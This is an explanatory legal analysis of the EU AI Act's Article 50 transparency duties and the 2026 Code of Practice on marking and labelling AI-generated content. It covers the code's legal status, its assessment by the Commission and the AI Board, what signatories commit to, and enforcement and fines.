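# Legal status, approval and enforcement of the EU code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content

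## What does the law require, and what is the code for?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 50 sets out when people must be told that they are talking to an AI system or that a picture, recording or text is AI-generated. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content describes practical ways to meet part of that article, but it is not legally binding. Everyone in the scope of Article 50 has the same legal duty to comply with it, whether or not they sign the code. The code and the law are easy to confuse because the code uses the Act's vocabulary and sorts its own measures into mandatory and optional ones.

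The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and classifies AI systems by risk. Article 50 covers systems that pose a risk of deception, such as impersonation, fraud or misinformation at scale. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the article's four duties one by one. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)), and anyone who uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on people must tell them so (Article 50(3)). The code covers only the other two duties, which are marking AI output (Article 50(2)) and labelling deepfakes and certain texts (Article 50(4)), along with the rules in Article 50(5) on how and when people must be informed.

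### Providers and deployers

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, whether free or paid. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The firm behind an image generator is a provider, and a newspaper whose editors use that generator is a deployer. A company that builds a generator in-house and makes deepfakes with it is both, so it has to mark the output and label the deepfakes. Anyone who retrains someone else's system and releases the result under a new name becomes the provider of the new system.

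The Act applies to a provider based outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output, with an allowance for stray use that the provider could not foresee. It also applies to a deployer based outside the EU who expects the material to circulate in the EU, and the European Commission considers posting a deepfake on the open internet enough to meet this condition.

The labelling duty in Article 50(4) of the AI Act falls on deployers, meaning those who use the AI professionally, and the definition has some large, deliberate exclusions. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that a private person who makes a deepfake and shares it on social media is outside the Act, unless the activity regularly earns that person money or belongs to a trade or business. The definition also excludes employees, whose employer is the deployer instead,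 brands that hire an advertising agency and leave it to decide whether and how to use AI, and platforms that only carry what others have made. So someone can make a deepfake for fun and a social network can spread it to millions of people, unlabelled, without anyone breaching Article 50(4). Other law may still apply, including the EU's rules for very large platforms.

### Marking by providers

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and to make it detectable as artificial. The provider of an image generator might hide a watermark in the pixels or attach signed metadata to the file. It must also give people a way to read the mark, and the European Commission considers a provider that marks its output without offering a means of detection to be non-compliant.

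The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The law does not require a particular technique. According to the Commission, providers may use one or several, and may rely on a mark built in by the maker of the underlying model, but they remain responsible for showing that it is good enough.

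This duty applies whether or not the output could fool anybody, so even a picture of a dragon needs a mark. The exceptions are for tools that only assist with standard editing, tools that do not substantially alter what the user put in, and systems authorised by law to detect, investigate or prosecute crime. The Commission also reads the article as excluding source code, very short outputs such as single words or image captions, and messages that pass only between machines. An AI agent's intermediate reasoning needs no mark, but a report it writes for a human reader must be marked.

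### Labelling by deployers

Marks are for software. Labels are for people, and Article 50(4) puts the duty to provide them on deployers, for two kinds of content.

One is the deepfake, an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, recording or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist or have existed. An advertiser that generates a fake celebrity endorsement must say that AI made it, in a form the audience can see or hear without special tools. Pointing to the provider's watermark is not enough. A cartoon of a historical event is not a deepfake, because nobody would think it was authentic.

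A lighter rule applies where the deepfake belongs to an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The makers of a film with a digitally de-aged actor still have to disclose the de-aging, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the film. The word "evidently" narrows the rule considerably. The European Commission's examples of content that does not qualify include a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product. If a piece both informs and entertains, its informative purpose takes precedence and it needs the ordinary label.

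The other kind is text that someone publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Here the Commission gives the example of an AI-written summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision. A storm warning that a weather institute generates for its social media page is another. An AI-written fantasy novel needs no label, nor does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. (The provider's marking duty covers text generally, so the novel may still need a mark.)

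Most professional publishers will look first to the exception, which lets a deployer leave the label off if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions must hold. One sentence on the Commission's question-and-answer page mentions only the review, and a small publisher that relied on it could fail to comply.

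Under the European Commission's standard for review, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of a text and, at a minimum, check its facts. A spell-check does not count as review, nor does having a second AI system check the first one's work while a human glances at the grammar. If an AI tool substantively rewrites part of a text after an editor has signed it off, the exception no longer applies. Readers should also be able to easily identify and contact whoever holds editorial responsibility. An article qualifies if a newspaper's editor-in-chief has checked it and the publishing company takes responsibility for it, but AI-written articles on EU policy that a website posts without anyone reading them first do not.

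Under Article 50(5), the information must be clear and distinguishable, must be given no later than when a person first encounters the content, and must meet applicable accessibility rules. The timing applies to each person separately, so a notice at the start of a deepfake video may be enough for viewers who watch from the beginning, but if people are likely to join halfway through, the deployer should repeat it where possible. A line in the terms of use that hardly anyone reads is not enough. For marking, the Commission interprets Article 50(5) to mean that detection tools should give results a human can understand.

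### How the code came about, and what is in it

None of these provisions specifies how strong a provider's watermark must be or where on the screen a deployer must put the label. Under the Act, the Commission is to encourage codes of practice to fill this gap. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements and enforces the AI Act, launched the drafting process in September 2025. It appointed six independent experts to lead the work, with one working group for providers' duties and another for deployers'. The European Commission's project page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes three rounds of consultation and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments. *Transparency of AI-generated content*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, counts two earlier drafts in the six months before the Commission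 published the final text on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, the body of member state representatives that advises on how the Act is applied, have since assessed the code as adequate.

The code has eight commitments in two sections, one for providers and one for deployers, and companies sign the section that fits their role. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), written for the European Audiovisual Observatory, summarises the commitments. Providers that sign commit to marking their output and doing their best to keep the marks from being removed; offering a detection solution with results that ordinary people can understand; making these solutions effective, reliable, robust and interoperable; and running a documented compliance process that includes testing before launch, staff training and cooperation with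 the authorities. Deployers that sign commit to using labels or icons that people will notice under normal conditions; keeping internal processes and review mechanisms in proportion to their size; disclosing deepfakes in artistic and similar works without spoiling the works; and, for text, having a policy for human review or editorial control and someone who holds editorial responsibility.

The European Commission distinguishes measures under these headings that are "mandatory and required for compliance" with Article 50(2) and (4) from purely voluntary ones. Preserving marks is required. Adding richer information about a file's origin to its metadata is optional, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) labels this measure optional in its table of contents. According to Munch, the code also encourages but does not require a button that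 lets users apply a visible label themselves, and joining a task force on a common EU icon. The icon comes in three variants, and deployers may use something else.

The code is voluntary, so it uses "mandatory" for what a signatory must do to follow it, based on the drafters' view of what Article 50 requires. The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. This is plainly right for companies that don't sign, since they can meet the same duties by other adequate means, but it is slightly overstated for signatories. The picture agencies' association CEPIC points out in *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* that signatories' terms and conditions must prohibit intentionally stripping metadata. That may be a sensible way to keep marks robust, but Article 50(2) contains no rule about terms and conditions.

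### The guidelines

The Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 give its view of what Article 50 means, while the code describes how to comply once a company knows that the article applies. For example, a company would use the guidelines to decide whether a talking-head video with an AI-generated background counts as a deepfake and, if it does, the code to decide where to put the label. The guidelines also cover the duties on chatbots and emotion recognition, for which there is no code.

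Neither the code nor the guidelines are legislation. The European Commission says its guidelines are non-binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could therefore reject the Commission's view of, for example, what counts as human review, even if a publisher had relied on it.

On 20 July the Commission approved only the content of the guidelines' English draft. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), formal adoption would follow once all the language versions existed, and the guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), carried 23 language versions at its last update on 5 November and describes the guidelines as adopted. Companies may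 thus have spent the first weeks under Article 50 with guidelines that were public but did not yet formally apply, although the article's duties were already in force.

### When the duties began

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, added Article 111(4) to the AI Act. Under that article, providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2).

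The concession covered only the marking duty, including the related detection requirement, for providers of existing systems. A firm that put an image generator on the EU market in March 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, while a firm that launched one in September had to comply from the first day. An advertising agency that used the March generator to make a deepfake in late August had to label it immediately, because the extra time never applied to Article 50(4). A chatbot that also generates pictures had to identify itself as AI from 2 August, regardless of when its pictures had to be marked.

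Some summaries get this wrong. The law firm Akin's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) gave the extension to AI systems that generate synthetic content without limiting it to those already on the market. The European Commission's explanatory page on the code mentions providers and deployers together and then refers to a transitional period for older systems, so a deployer could easily think the period applied to it. Even the guidelines are slightly wrong, because they extend the transition to systems "put into service" before August, which would include a generator built purely for a company's own use. Article 111(4), which is the law where the two differ, mentions only systems placed on the market. Now that 2 December has passed, the point matters only for judging what companies did between August and December.

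The European Commission does not expect anyone to mark output or label deepfakes from before 2 August, though it encourages people who hold or distribute unlabelled deepfakes to label them where the effort is reasonable. For text on matters of public interest, the publication date also counts, so an article that an AI system wrote in July and a website published in September needs a label unless it qualifies for the editorial exception.

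## Who judges the code, and can the Commission make it binding?

The European Commission judges the code, with advice from the AI Board, but can no longer make it binding. Until 27 July 2026, the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act, a binding measure that sets uniform conditions for applying an EU law. The 2026 amending regulation removed that power. The Commission can still write its own binding rules on marking and labelling, but only if it finds the code inadequate. It found the code adequate on 8 July 2026.

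### The old wording and the new

Article 50(7) of the AI Act covers codes on marking and labelling. It uses the procedure that Article 56(6) sets out for codes on general-purpose AI models, the large models on which developers build many different products. The EU's amending regulation replaced both paragraphs in full.

| | 2024 text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who encourages codes | The AI Office | The Commission |
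| Who assesses them | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Test for a marking and labelling code | None of its own | Whether following the code is adequate to ensure compliance with Article 50(2) and (4) |
| Approval | The Commission may approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union" | No such power |
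| If the code is inadequate | The Commission may adopt common rules by implementing act | The same |

Replacing the AI Office with the Commission changes little, since the AI Office is part of the Commission. The Board's role has changed more. Under the 2024 text, it assessed codes jointly with the AI Office, whereas now it gives an opinion and the Commission decides. The Commission must take "utmost account" of that opinion, a term the Act does not define. In EU law, it is usually understood to mean that the Commission may depart from the opinion if it has good reasons and explains them, so the Board can strongly influence the decision but cannot block it.

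The new text also requires the Commission to assess the code ("shall") against the marking and labelling duties the code covers. The 2024 text allowed the Commission to approve such a code ("may") but did not expressly require anyone to assess one. The only test in Article 56(6) was whether a code covered the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, which is of little use for judging a watermark or a label.

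### What "general validity" could have meant

The 2024 Act never defined "general validity", which can be read in two ways. On the broader reading, approval would have made the code binding on every provider and deployer, including those that had refused to sign. Recital 117 of the Act gives some support to this reading, because it presents approval and common rules as alternatives, and common rules would certainly bind everyone. On the narrower reading, approval would have obliged authorities in all 27 member states to accept the code as a good way of complying, while companies remained free to choose another.

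Approval probably does not make a code binding on providers that choose not to adhere to it. Article 53(4) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models that do not adhere to an approved code to show that they comply by other adequate means. That requirement would be pointless if an approved code bound them anyway. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, uses the phrase "general validity within the Union" in a similar way. The Commission can give a privacy code of conduct this status, but companies still decide whether to join it.

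A company outside the code could therefore still have complied in another way, but any national authority could have compared its methods with a benchmark that had legal force across the EU. The company might also have found it difficult to argue that the benchmark was too strict, since the Commission and the member states would already have endorsed it.

### The reason for removing the power

The Commission itself proposed giving up the power in November 2025. In recital 41 of the amending regulation, Parliament and Council explain that they wanted the Commission to set harmonised conditions only where strictly necessary. They reasoned that a code of practice does not strictly need an implementing act, because codes have "limited legal effect" and in particular do not give companies a presumption of conformity.

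This reasoning is partly circular. An unapproved code has limited legal effect, and approval was the one step that might have given it more. The recital uses the limited effect of the codes as they stood to justify removing the means of strengthening them. That justification would be complete only if approval had added nothing, but even on the modest reading, approval would have constrained national authorities.

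Still, the legislature had a sensible practical case for using an assessment instead of an approving act. The code was published less than eight weeks before the start of the duties, which left little time to draft an approving act and put it to a vote. A company deciding in July how to mark its images mainly needed to know whether the Commission thought the code was good enough, and it could learn that sooner from a published assessment.

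The change had two drawbacks that recital 41 does not mention. Approval would have required a formal procedure in which member state representatives voted on the draft. They now influence the outcome through the Board's opinion, which the Commission can override. Member states, and in some circumstances companies, can also ask the EU courts to annul an implementing act. The courts will not normally hear challenges to non-binding opinions, so a company that thinks the Commission has judged the code too generously or too harshly has no obvious way to contest the finding directly.

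### The assessment of July 2026

The Commission reached its conclusion on 8 July and the AI Board reached the same one on 9 July, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Both acted before 27 July, and therefore under the 2024 text. They almost certainly knew that an amendment was coming, because Parliament had approved the amending regulation on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, the same day as the Commission's opinion.

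The order of events also fits the old law better than the new. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026) dates the Commission's opinion one day before the Board's assessment. That order is unremarkable under the old law, which had the two bodies assess the code side by side. Under the present law, the Board would need to give its opinion first because the Commission must take account of it.

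The Commission and the Board both asked whether the code adequately covers the duties in Article 50(2), (4) and (5) and helps companies carry them out. This was slightly wider than the test now in Article 50(7), which mentions only paragraphs 2 and 4. Their most substantive finding, as the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports, was that no single existing technique achieves all four qualities that Article 50(2) requires of marking. They accepted the code's solution of combining two techniques, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The metadata can hold a detailed record of a file's origin but is lost when somebody takes a screenshot, while the watermark survives more handling but carries less information.

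The code relaxes this requirement for providers where the output stays inside a physically controlled, closed environment, or where the content cannot carry embedded metadata, as with free-form text. Faegre Drinker notes that robust ways of marking text remain limited, which makes text the weakest part of the scheme.

Interoperability is another weak point. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to put in place a solution that makes watermark detection interoperable, two months after the last providers came under the marking duty. The Commission and the Board therefore judged the code adequate before watermarks had one of the four qualities the law requires. They can defend this by citing the words "as far as technically feasible" in Article 50(2), which is reasonable if the solution does not yet exist. But on this point they assessed a plan, and nobody can check their finding until the solution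 is in use.

Both bodies cautioned that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code, which the European Commission (2026) published in June, already contained this caveat. European Outdoor Group's *EC unveils final Code of Practice on AI-generated content*, a trade association's summary of the two assessments, adds that authorities may still examine what a company has implemented. A provider that signed the code could still breach Article 50(2) if its watermark failed after ordinary compression.

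The Commission issued its finding as an opinion, which has no binding force under the EU treaties. A national authority or a court could in principle disagree with it, though an authority would need strong reasons to tell a company that a code the Commission had found adequate was not good enough.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted an act approving the code. Published accounts of the events in July mention an opinion and an assessment but no implementing act, and the Commission has had no power to adopt one since 27 July. The new Article 50(7) does not set aside the July finding, so the code is today a voluntary document that the Commission and the Board have assessed as adequate.

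Official wording has made this easy to misread. During drafting, the European Commission's *Marking and labelling of AI-generated content* said that the code would serve as a compliance tool "if approved by the Commission", which matched the 2024 text reasonably well. In its June 2026 press release, the European Commission (2026) then anticipated that it and the AI Board would "approve the Code as adequate". That phrase conflates approval with a finding of adequacy. The Board has never had the power to approve a code, and the Commission could do so only by implementing act. A later press release from the European Commission (2026) more carefully said that the two bodies had "confirmed" the code as an adequate voluntary means of showing compliance. Digital Policy Alert lists the code as "adopted" on 9 July, which could suggest a legal act to anyone who reads only the headline.

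### The 2025 code for general-purpose models

The marking and labelling code is the second to receive a positive assessment. The first was the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies that build general-purpose models. It was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the Board found it adequate on 1 August, a day before the duties it covers began to apply. Both codes went through much the same process, in which independent experts drafted the text and the two bodies then assessed it.

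The Act gives the marking and labelling code less explicit support than the code for general-purpose models. Article 53(4) expressly allows providers of those models to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Article 50 has no equivalent provision for the marking and labelling code, and Recital 41 repeats the permission only for codes for general-purpose models. (Recital 41 also cites Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, where it presumably means Article 55(2).) Companies that use the marking and labelling code must therefore rely on statements by the Commission and the Board and on the adequacy test in Article 50(7), which is a somewhat weaker basis than an express permission.

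The fallback powers differ too. For general-purpose models, Article 56(9) lets the Commission set common rules if a code is inadequate or cannot be finished by 2 August 2025. Article 50(7) allows common rules only if a code is inadequate. If the talks on marking and labelling had failed to produce a final text, the Commission would have had to argue that the lack of a code counted as inadequacy.

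### How common rules would come about

The Commission would first take utmost account of the Board's opinion, find the code inadequate and publish that assessment. Under Article 50(7), it "may" then adopt common rules, but it does not have to. It could instead ask the drafters to revise the code or leave companies with only the text of Article 50.

If the Commission chose to act, it would draft an implementing act setting out how providers must mark content, how deployers must label it, or both. An implementing act can fill in the details of a law but cannot amend it or add to it. The Commission could probably specify a minimum strength for watermarks, because Article 50(2) already requires marking to be robust. It would have a weaker legal case for copying the code's rule on signatories' terms and conditions, which has no counterpart in Article 50(2).

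The draft would then go to a committee of member state representatives, chaired by a Commission official who has no vote. Article 98(2) of the AI Act applies the examination procedure in Regulation (EU) No 182/2011, the general law on how member states control the Commission's implementing powers. The committee decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

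If a qualified majority votes in favour, the Commission must adopt the act. If a qualified majority votes against, the Commission may not adopt it, but can submit an amended draft within two months or take the original to an appeal committee within one month. Often there is no qualified majority either way, and the Commission may then generally adopt the act unless more than half of the committee's members oppose it. In a few sensitive fields, including the protection of human health or safety, the Commission cannot adopt the act without a favourable vote. That exception probably would not apply here, because the marking and labelling duties are mainly about deception, but a government that disliked the draft could argue that it does.

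Parliament and the Council have no vote at this stage. Either can object that the draft goes beyond the powers the Act confers, and the Commission must then review the draft and explain whether it will keep, change or withdraw it. Once in force, the common rules would bind every provider and deployer they covered, including those that had not signed the code. A company that had been complying by another adequate method would have to change it wherever the rules prescribed a different one.

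### Could the Commission do this after a positive finding?

The Commission could probably find the code inadequate even after first judging it adequate, but it would need to make a new assessment. Article 50(7) sets no deadline for finding a code inadequate and does not limit the Commission to a single assessment. Article 56(6) requires the Commission and the Board to monitor and evaluate codes regularly, which would serve little purpose if the first assessment were final. One could argue that the power in Article 50(7) was meant only for a code that failed at the outset, but the text contains no such restriction.

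The code is adequate if adhering to it is enough to ensure compliance with Article 50. If somebody released a free tool that stripped every common watermark, a company could follow the code fully and still produce content that nobody could detect as AI-generated. The Commission would then have good grounds to change its mind about the code's adequacy. If signatories ignored their commitments, or if few companies signed, the code itself might still be adequate, and the remedy would be to enforce Article 50 against the companies concerned.

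The Commission cannot turn a good code into law, and it can impose binding rules only after declaring that the code it promoted and endorsed has failed. That would embarrass the Commission and unsettle companies that had built their systems around the code. Revising the code would be easier. The Commission has said that the AI Office will review it at least every two years and may facilitate formal updates as the technology changes, so a weakness in the watermarking measures would more likely lead to a new version of the code than to binding common rules.

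## What does a company gain by signing, and what does it risk?

A company that signs the code gets a recognised way to show, in every member state, that it meets its marking or labelling duties, and it can expect fewer questions from the authorities. But an authority can still find that a signatory has broken Article 50, and the records that signatories promise to keep may help the authority do so.

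### How signing works

According to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a senior executive or someone else with authority to bind the company signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. Any provider or deployer with duties under Article 50(2) or (4) may sign. Companies that supply only a generative model and companies that sell watermarking or detection tools may also sign, although Article 50(2) does not bind them. They would presumably do so for commercial reasons, since an app developer that buys a signatory's watermark can reuse the supplier's test results and documentation.

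Companies sign a whole section or none of it. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* rules out signing individual commitments, so a provider that is happy to watermark its images but does not want to offer a free detector has to accept both or stay out. (A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users of a detector that is expensive to run.)

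Companies that sent the form by the evening of 27 July 2026 were included on the first public list, but others can still sign. The Commission began collecting signatures before it had finished assessing the code, so it made them conditional on a positive assessment.

A company can leave almost as easily as it signs, by having an executive of the same rank as the original signatory send a letter. It then loses the benefits of signing, but Article 50 still applies to it. These terms come from the Commission's questions and answers, because the code has no clause on withdrawal. The code has no clause on periodic review either, but the Commission has promised a review at least every two years. In its answers, the Commission leaves open whether an existing signature would cover a revised code. This matters to a company that accepts the 2026 version but might object to a stricter one in 2028.

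Signatories do not file regular compliance reports. Under the European Commission's published text, providers keep a high-level description of how they carry out each measure and test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards. Providers hand over the description and give access to their marking and detection tools if a market surveillance authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers document how they label, in proportion to their size, and promptly fix missing or wrong labels after a credible report. A publisher that relies on human review needs a written policy but does not have to log the review of each article.

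### The legal effect

According to the July assessment, which Reed Smith quotes, companies may rely on the code to show compliance wherever they are based and whichever authority supervises them, but adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. So a Danish company whose image generator has users in Spain can show a Spanish authority the same documents it would show a Danish one.

The European Commission also says that enforcement for signatories will focus on monitoring adherence to the code. This is probably the most valuable benefit of signing, because it replaces the open question of whether a watermark is robust enough with something closer to a checklist. But this is a statement of priorities on a web page that does not bind national authorities, and the Commission itself could still look beyond the checklist.

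In one sentence of its answers on signing, the Commission extends the benefit to Article 50(3), the duty on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. This looks like a mistake for Article 50(4), since the code has no measures on either technology.

A presumption of conformity would be worth more to a company than permission to rely on the code. Under such a presumption, a company that follows a given standard is treated as complying with the law unless an authority shows why following it was not enough. Article 40 of the AI Act grants this presumption for harmonised standards, but only for the requirements on high-risk AI systems and the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. The marking and labelling duties are in Article 50, which belongs to a chapter that Article 40 does not mention, so even a finished European standard on watermarking would create no presumption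 of conformity with them.

The Act treats general-purpose models quite differently, mainly through Article 53(4):

| What the company does | General-purpose models | Marking and labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a code | The Act lets it rely on the code until a harmonised standard exists | No clause in Article 50; the Commission and the Board say it may rely on the code |
| Follows a harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity | No presumption, though a standard can be evidence of the state of the art in marking |
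| Does neither | The Act requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance to the Commission | No clause in Article 50; the Commission expects it to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means |

For companies that do neither, the Commission has in effect applied a rule from Article 53(4) to Article 50. Authorities can still ask a company how it marks its output, and a company that can't answer would be in trouble. But to impose a fine, an authority would normally have to prove a breach of Article 50, and it can't do that just by showing that the company didn't sign.

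### A signatory whose watermark fails

Suppose a provider has signed Section 1 and marks its images with digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Users post the images on a platform that strips the metadata and compresses the files, destroying the watermark. The competent market surveillance authority then asks the provider for an explanation.

The authority can hardly object to the choice of techniques, since the Commission and the Board have accepted that combination, but it can still question whether the marks work. The code requires marks to withstand compression, cropping, screenshots and even printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. It judges the layers together, so a strong watermark can make up for lost metadata, but here both layers have been lost. The provider would need to show the authority that it had tested the marks under realistic conditions, what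 error rates it had found, and that the state of the art allowed nothing much better. If a competitor's watermark survives on the same platform, it will be very difficult to show that nothing much better was possible. The provider would also have to show what it did after learning of the problem, because signatories commit to corrective action.

If a company's watermark fails in everyday use, the company will usually have breached both the code and the law, and having signed will be of little help. A company that follows the code fully will probably rarely break Article 50(2). Both the code and the article require only what is technically feasible, so a failure that nobody could have prevented should not normally breach either.

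### A non-signatory whose different method works

A provider that has not signed might use one excellent watermark with no metadata. The code would generally require a second layer, but Article 50(2) does not specify how many marks output must carry. The provider has to satisfy the market surveillance authority that its single mark has the four qualities in the article, as far as technically feasible, but not that the mark is better than the code's combination. Interoperability may be the hardest quality to show, since a mark that only the provider's own detector can read is not much use to a newsroom checking pictures from dozens of generators.

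The European Commission warns that non-signatories may still have to carry out a gap analysis, comparing their measures with those in the code. In this case the analysis would show a missing layer, and the provider would have to explain why it did not need one.

A signatory with the same watermark would have to make a similar argument, so signing does not save a company with an unusual method much work. The code allows for alternative techniques in future, possibly just one, if a signatory can prove that its approach performs at least as well as the code requires. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the signatory may use its own documented tests, subject to review by the authority.

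Under the code, a visual label must have the capital letters "AI" as its main element. A newspaper that has not signed might instead print "Artificial intelligence made this picture" in large type across a fake photograph. That label would depart from the code, but it is hard to see how it could breach Article 50(4).

### Is breaking a commitment an offence?

The AI Act penalises breaches of Article 50, not breaches of the code, but a broken commitment is evidence that a signatory has breached Article 50. The strength of that evidence depends on the commitment. A signatory that applies no watermark to its images has probably also broken Article 50(2), unless it uses an equally good alternative. A signatory whose terms and conditions do not ban metadata stripping has probably not broken the law, although it has broken the code.

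The code defines every measure containing the word "will", including the ban on metadata stripping, as necessary for complying with Article 50. A court could disagree, but an authority would probably start from the drafters' view. A signatory would also find it hard to argue that a measure it had accepted was unnecessary.

Signing may also create a consumer-law risk. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader can mislead consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided this is likely to affect what they buy. This rule might cover a provider that used its signature to sell subscriptions, though it is uncertain whether the AI code counts as a "code of conduct" under the directive.

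Against these risks, adherence may count in a company's favour when an authority sets a fine.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's list had 266 signatories when it was last updated on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. About half of the July signatories were small and recently founded companies.

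Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the provider section but not the deployer section. They have therefore committed to marking what their systems produce, but not to following the code's rules on labelling deepfakes they publish themselves, although the legal duty to label still applies to them. Lufthansa, Lenovo, Getty Images and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs signed both sections. The deployer section's signatories also include the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and a number of Greek and Lithuanian news sites. Dentsu announced in August that it was the first global marketing and advertising holding company to sign, and presented the decision as a matter of trust.

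Amazon, Apple and xAI are not on the list. None appears to have publicly refused to sign or given a reason for not signing, and absence from the list does not show that a company is breaking the law. Reports of Meta refusing to sign an EU code concern the 2025 code for general-purpose models. Engadget's *Google will sign EU's AI Code of Practice* is also about that earlier code, although its headline could be mistaken for news from July 2026.

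Google announced on 24 July 2026 that it was signing the marking and labelling code. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented the signature as an extension of the company's work on its SynthID watermark. Massin, who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, also warned that more regulatory complexity could harm competitiveness while the technology is still developing, and that too many overlapping labels could confuse the people they are meant to help. The post names five companies working with Google on SynthID: Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Of these, only OpenAI was on the Commission's list in November, so a company can evidently be interested in shared watermarking without wanting to sign.

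### Is the code voluntary in name only?

The best evidence for this view is the Commission's own description of what non-signatories face. They may receive more requests for information or access, will probably have to supply more detail, and may have to do the gap analysis. Faegre Drinker concludes that refusing to sign will probably be more demanding in practice. A company that must compare itself with the code and justify each difference is already treating the code as the standard. The code's definitions also support this view. In the provider section, "will" marks what a signatory needs to do to comply with Article 50, but the deployer section leaves out the reference to signatories and reads as if its measures were necessary for everyone.

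Google objected to much of this in its response to the second draft. It argued that requiring two layers of marking was inconsistent with Article 50(2), that a rule against removing marks wrongly made providers responsible for enforcement, and that vague optional measures could set unclear standards even for non-signatories. The drafters clarified the optional measures but kept the two layers for most content and the ban on stripping metadata. Google still signed. This could mean that staying out looked worse than signing, or that Google, which has its own watermark, found the final text tolerable.

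The European Commission replies that not signing is no breach of the Act, and that any enforcement would follow from breaking Article 50. This is legally correct, but a company that does not sign may still have to answer additional requests, even if its marking is lawful. Some of that extra work is unavoidable, because an authority knows less about a company that has not said what it does. The gap analysis is harder to justify, because Article 50 does not require one and a non-signatory with good test results should be able to answer an authority without it.

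### Is it too weak?

Critics could also complain that the code requires too little. It sets no maximum error rate for detection and no minimum survival rate for watermarks, and providers test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones appear. It does not require independent audits. Text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) needs no watermark, and providers may restrict watermark detectors for free-form text to verified experts. The code only encourages platforms that sign to preserve metadata, although a mark that disappears on upload is of little use to the public. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reported that the second draft, in March 2026, relaxed the providers' obligations. Signatories can also withdraw by letter.

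The European Commission presents the code as a practical framework for meeting the law. It says that the duties themselves are binding, that authorities will monitor adherence, and that the AI Office can facilitate updates as the technology improves. This makes the code's lack of separate penalties less of a weakness than it first appears, but its lack of numerical standards is a more serious problem. If each provider chooses its own tests, an authority will struggle to tell a poor watermark from the best one possible, and the phrase "as far as technically feasible" could excuse either. Under the code, the AI Office is expected to endorse benchmarks after consulting the AI Board and a task force of signatories and others, but no date has been set.

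## Who enforces the duties, and how large can the fines be?

The AI Office supervises the biggest AI developers and online platforms, while national authorities supervise almost everyone else, including nearly all deployers. A large company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced an investigation or a fine under Article 50.

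### Who supervises whom

The European Union's amending regulation rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act, which now makes the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. The second is systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search among the services affected.

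The 2024 text already let the AI Office supervise AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, but it did not make that power exclusive or extend it to sister companies and platforms. Older descriptions of who supervises AI systems can therefore be misleading. In April 2026, for example, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* described the AI Office as the supervisor of general-purpose models and national authorities as the supervisors of AI systems.

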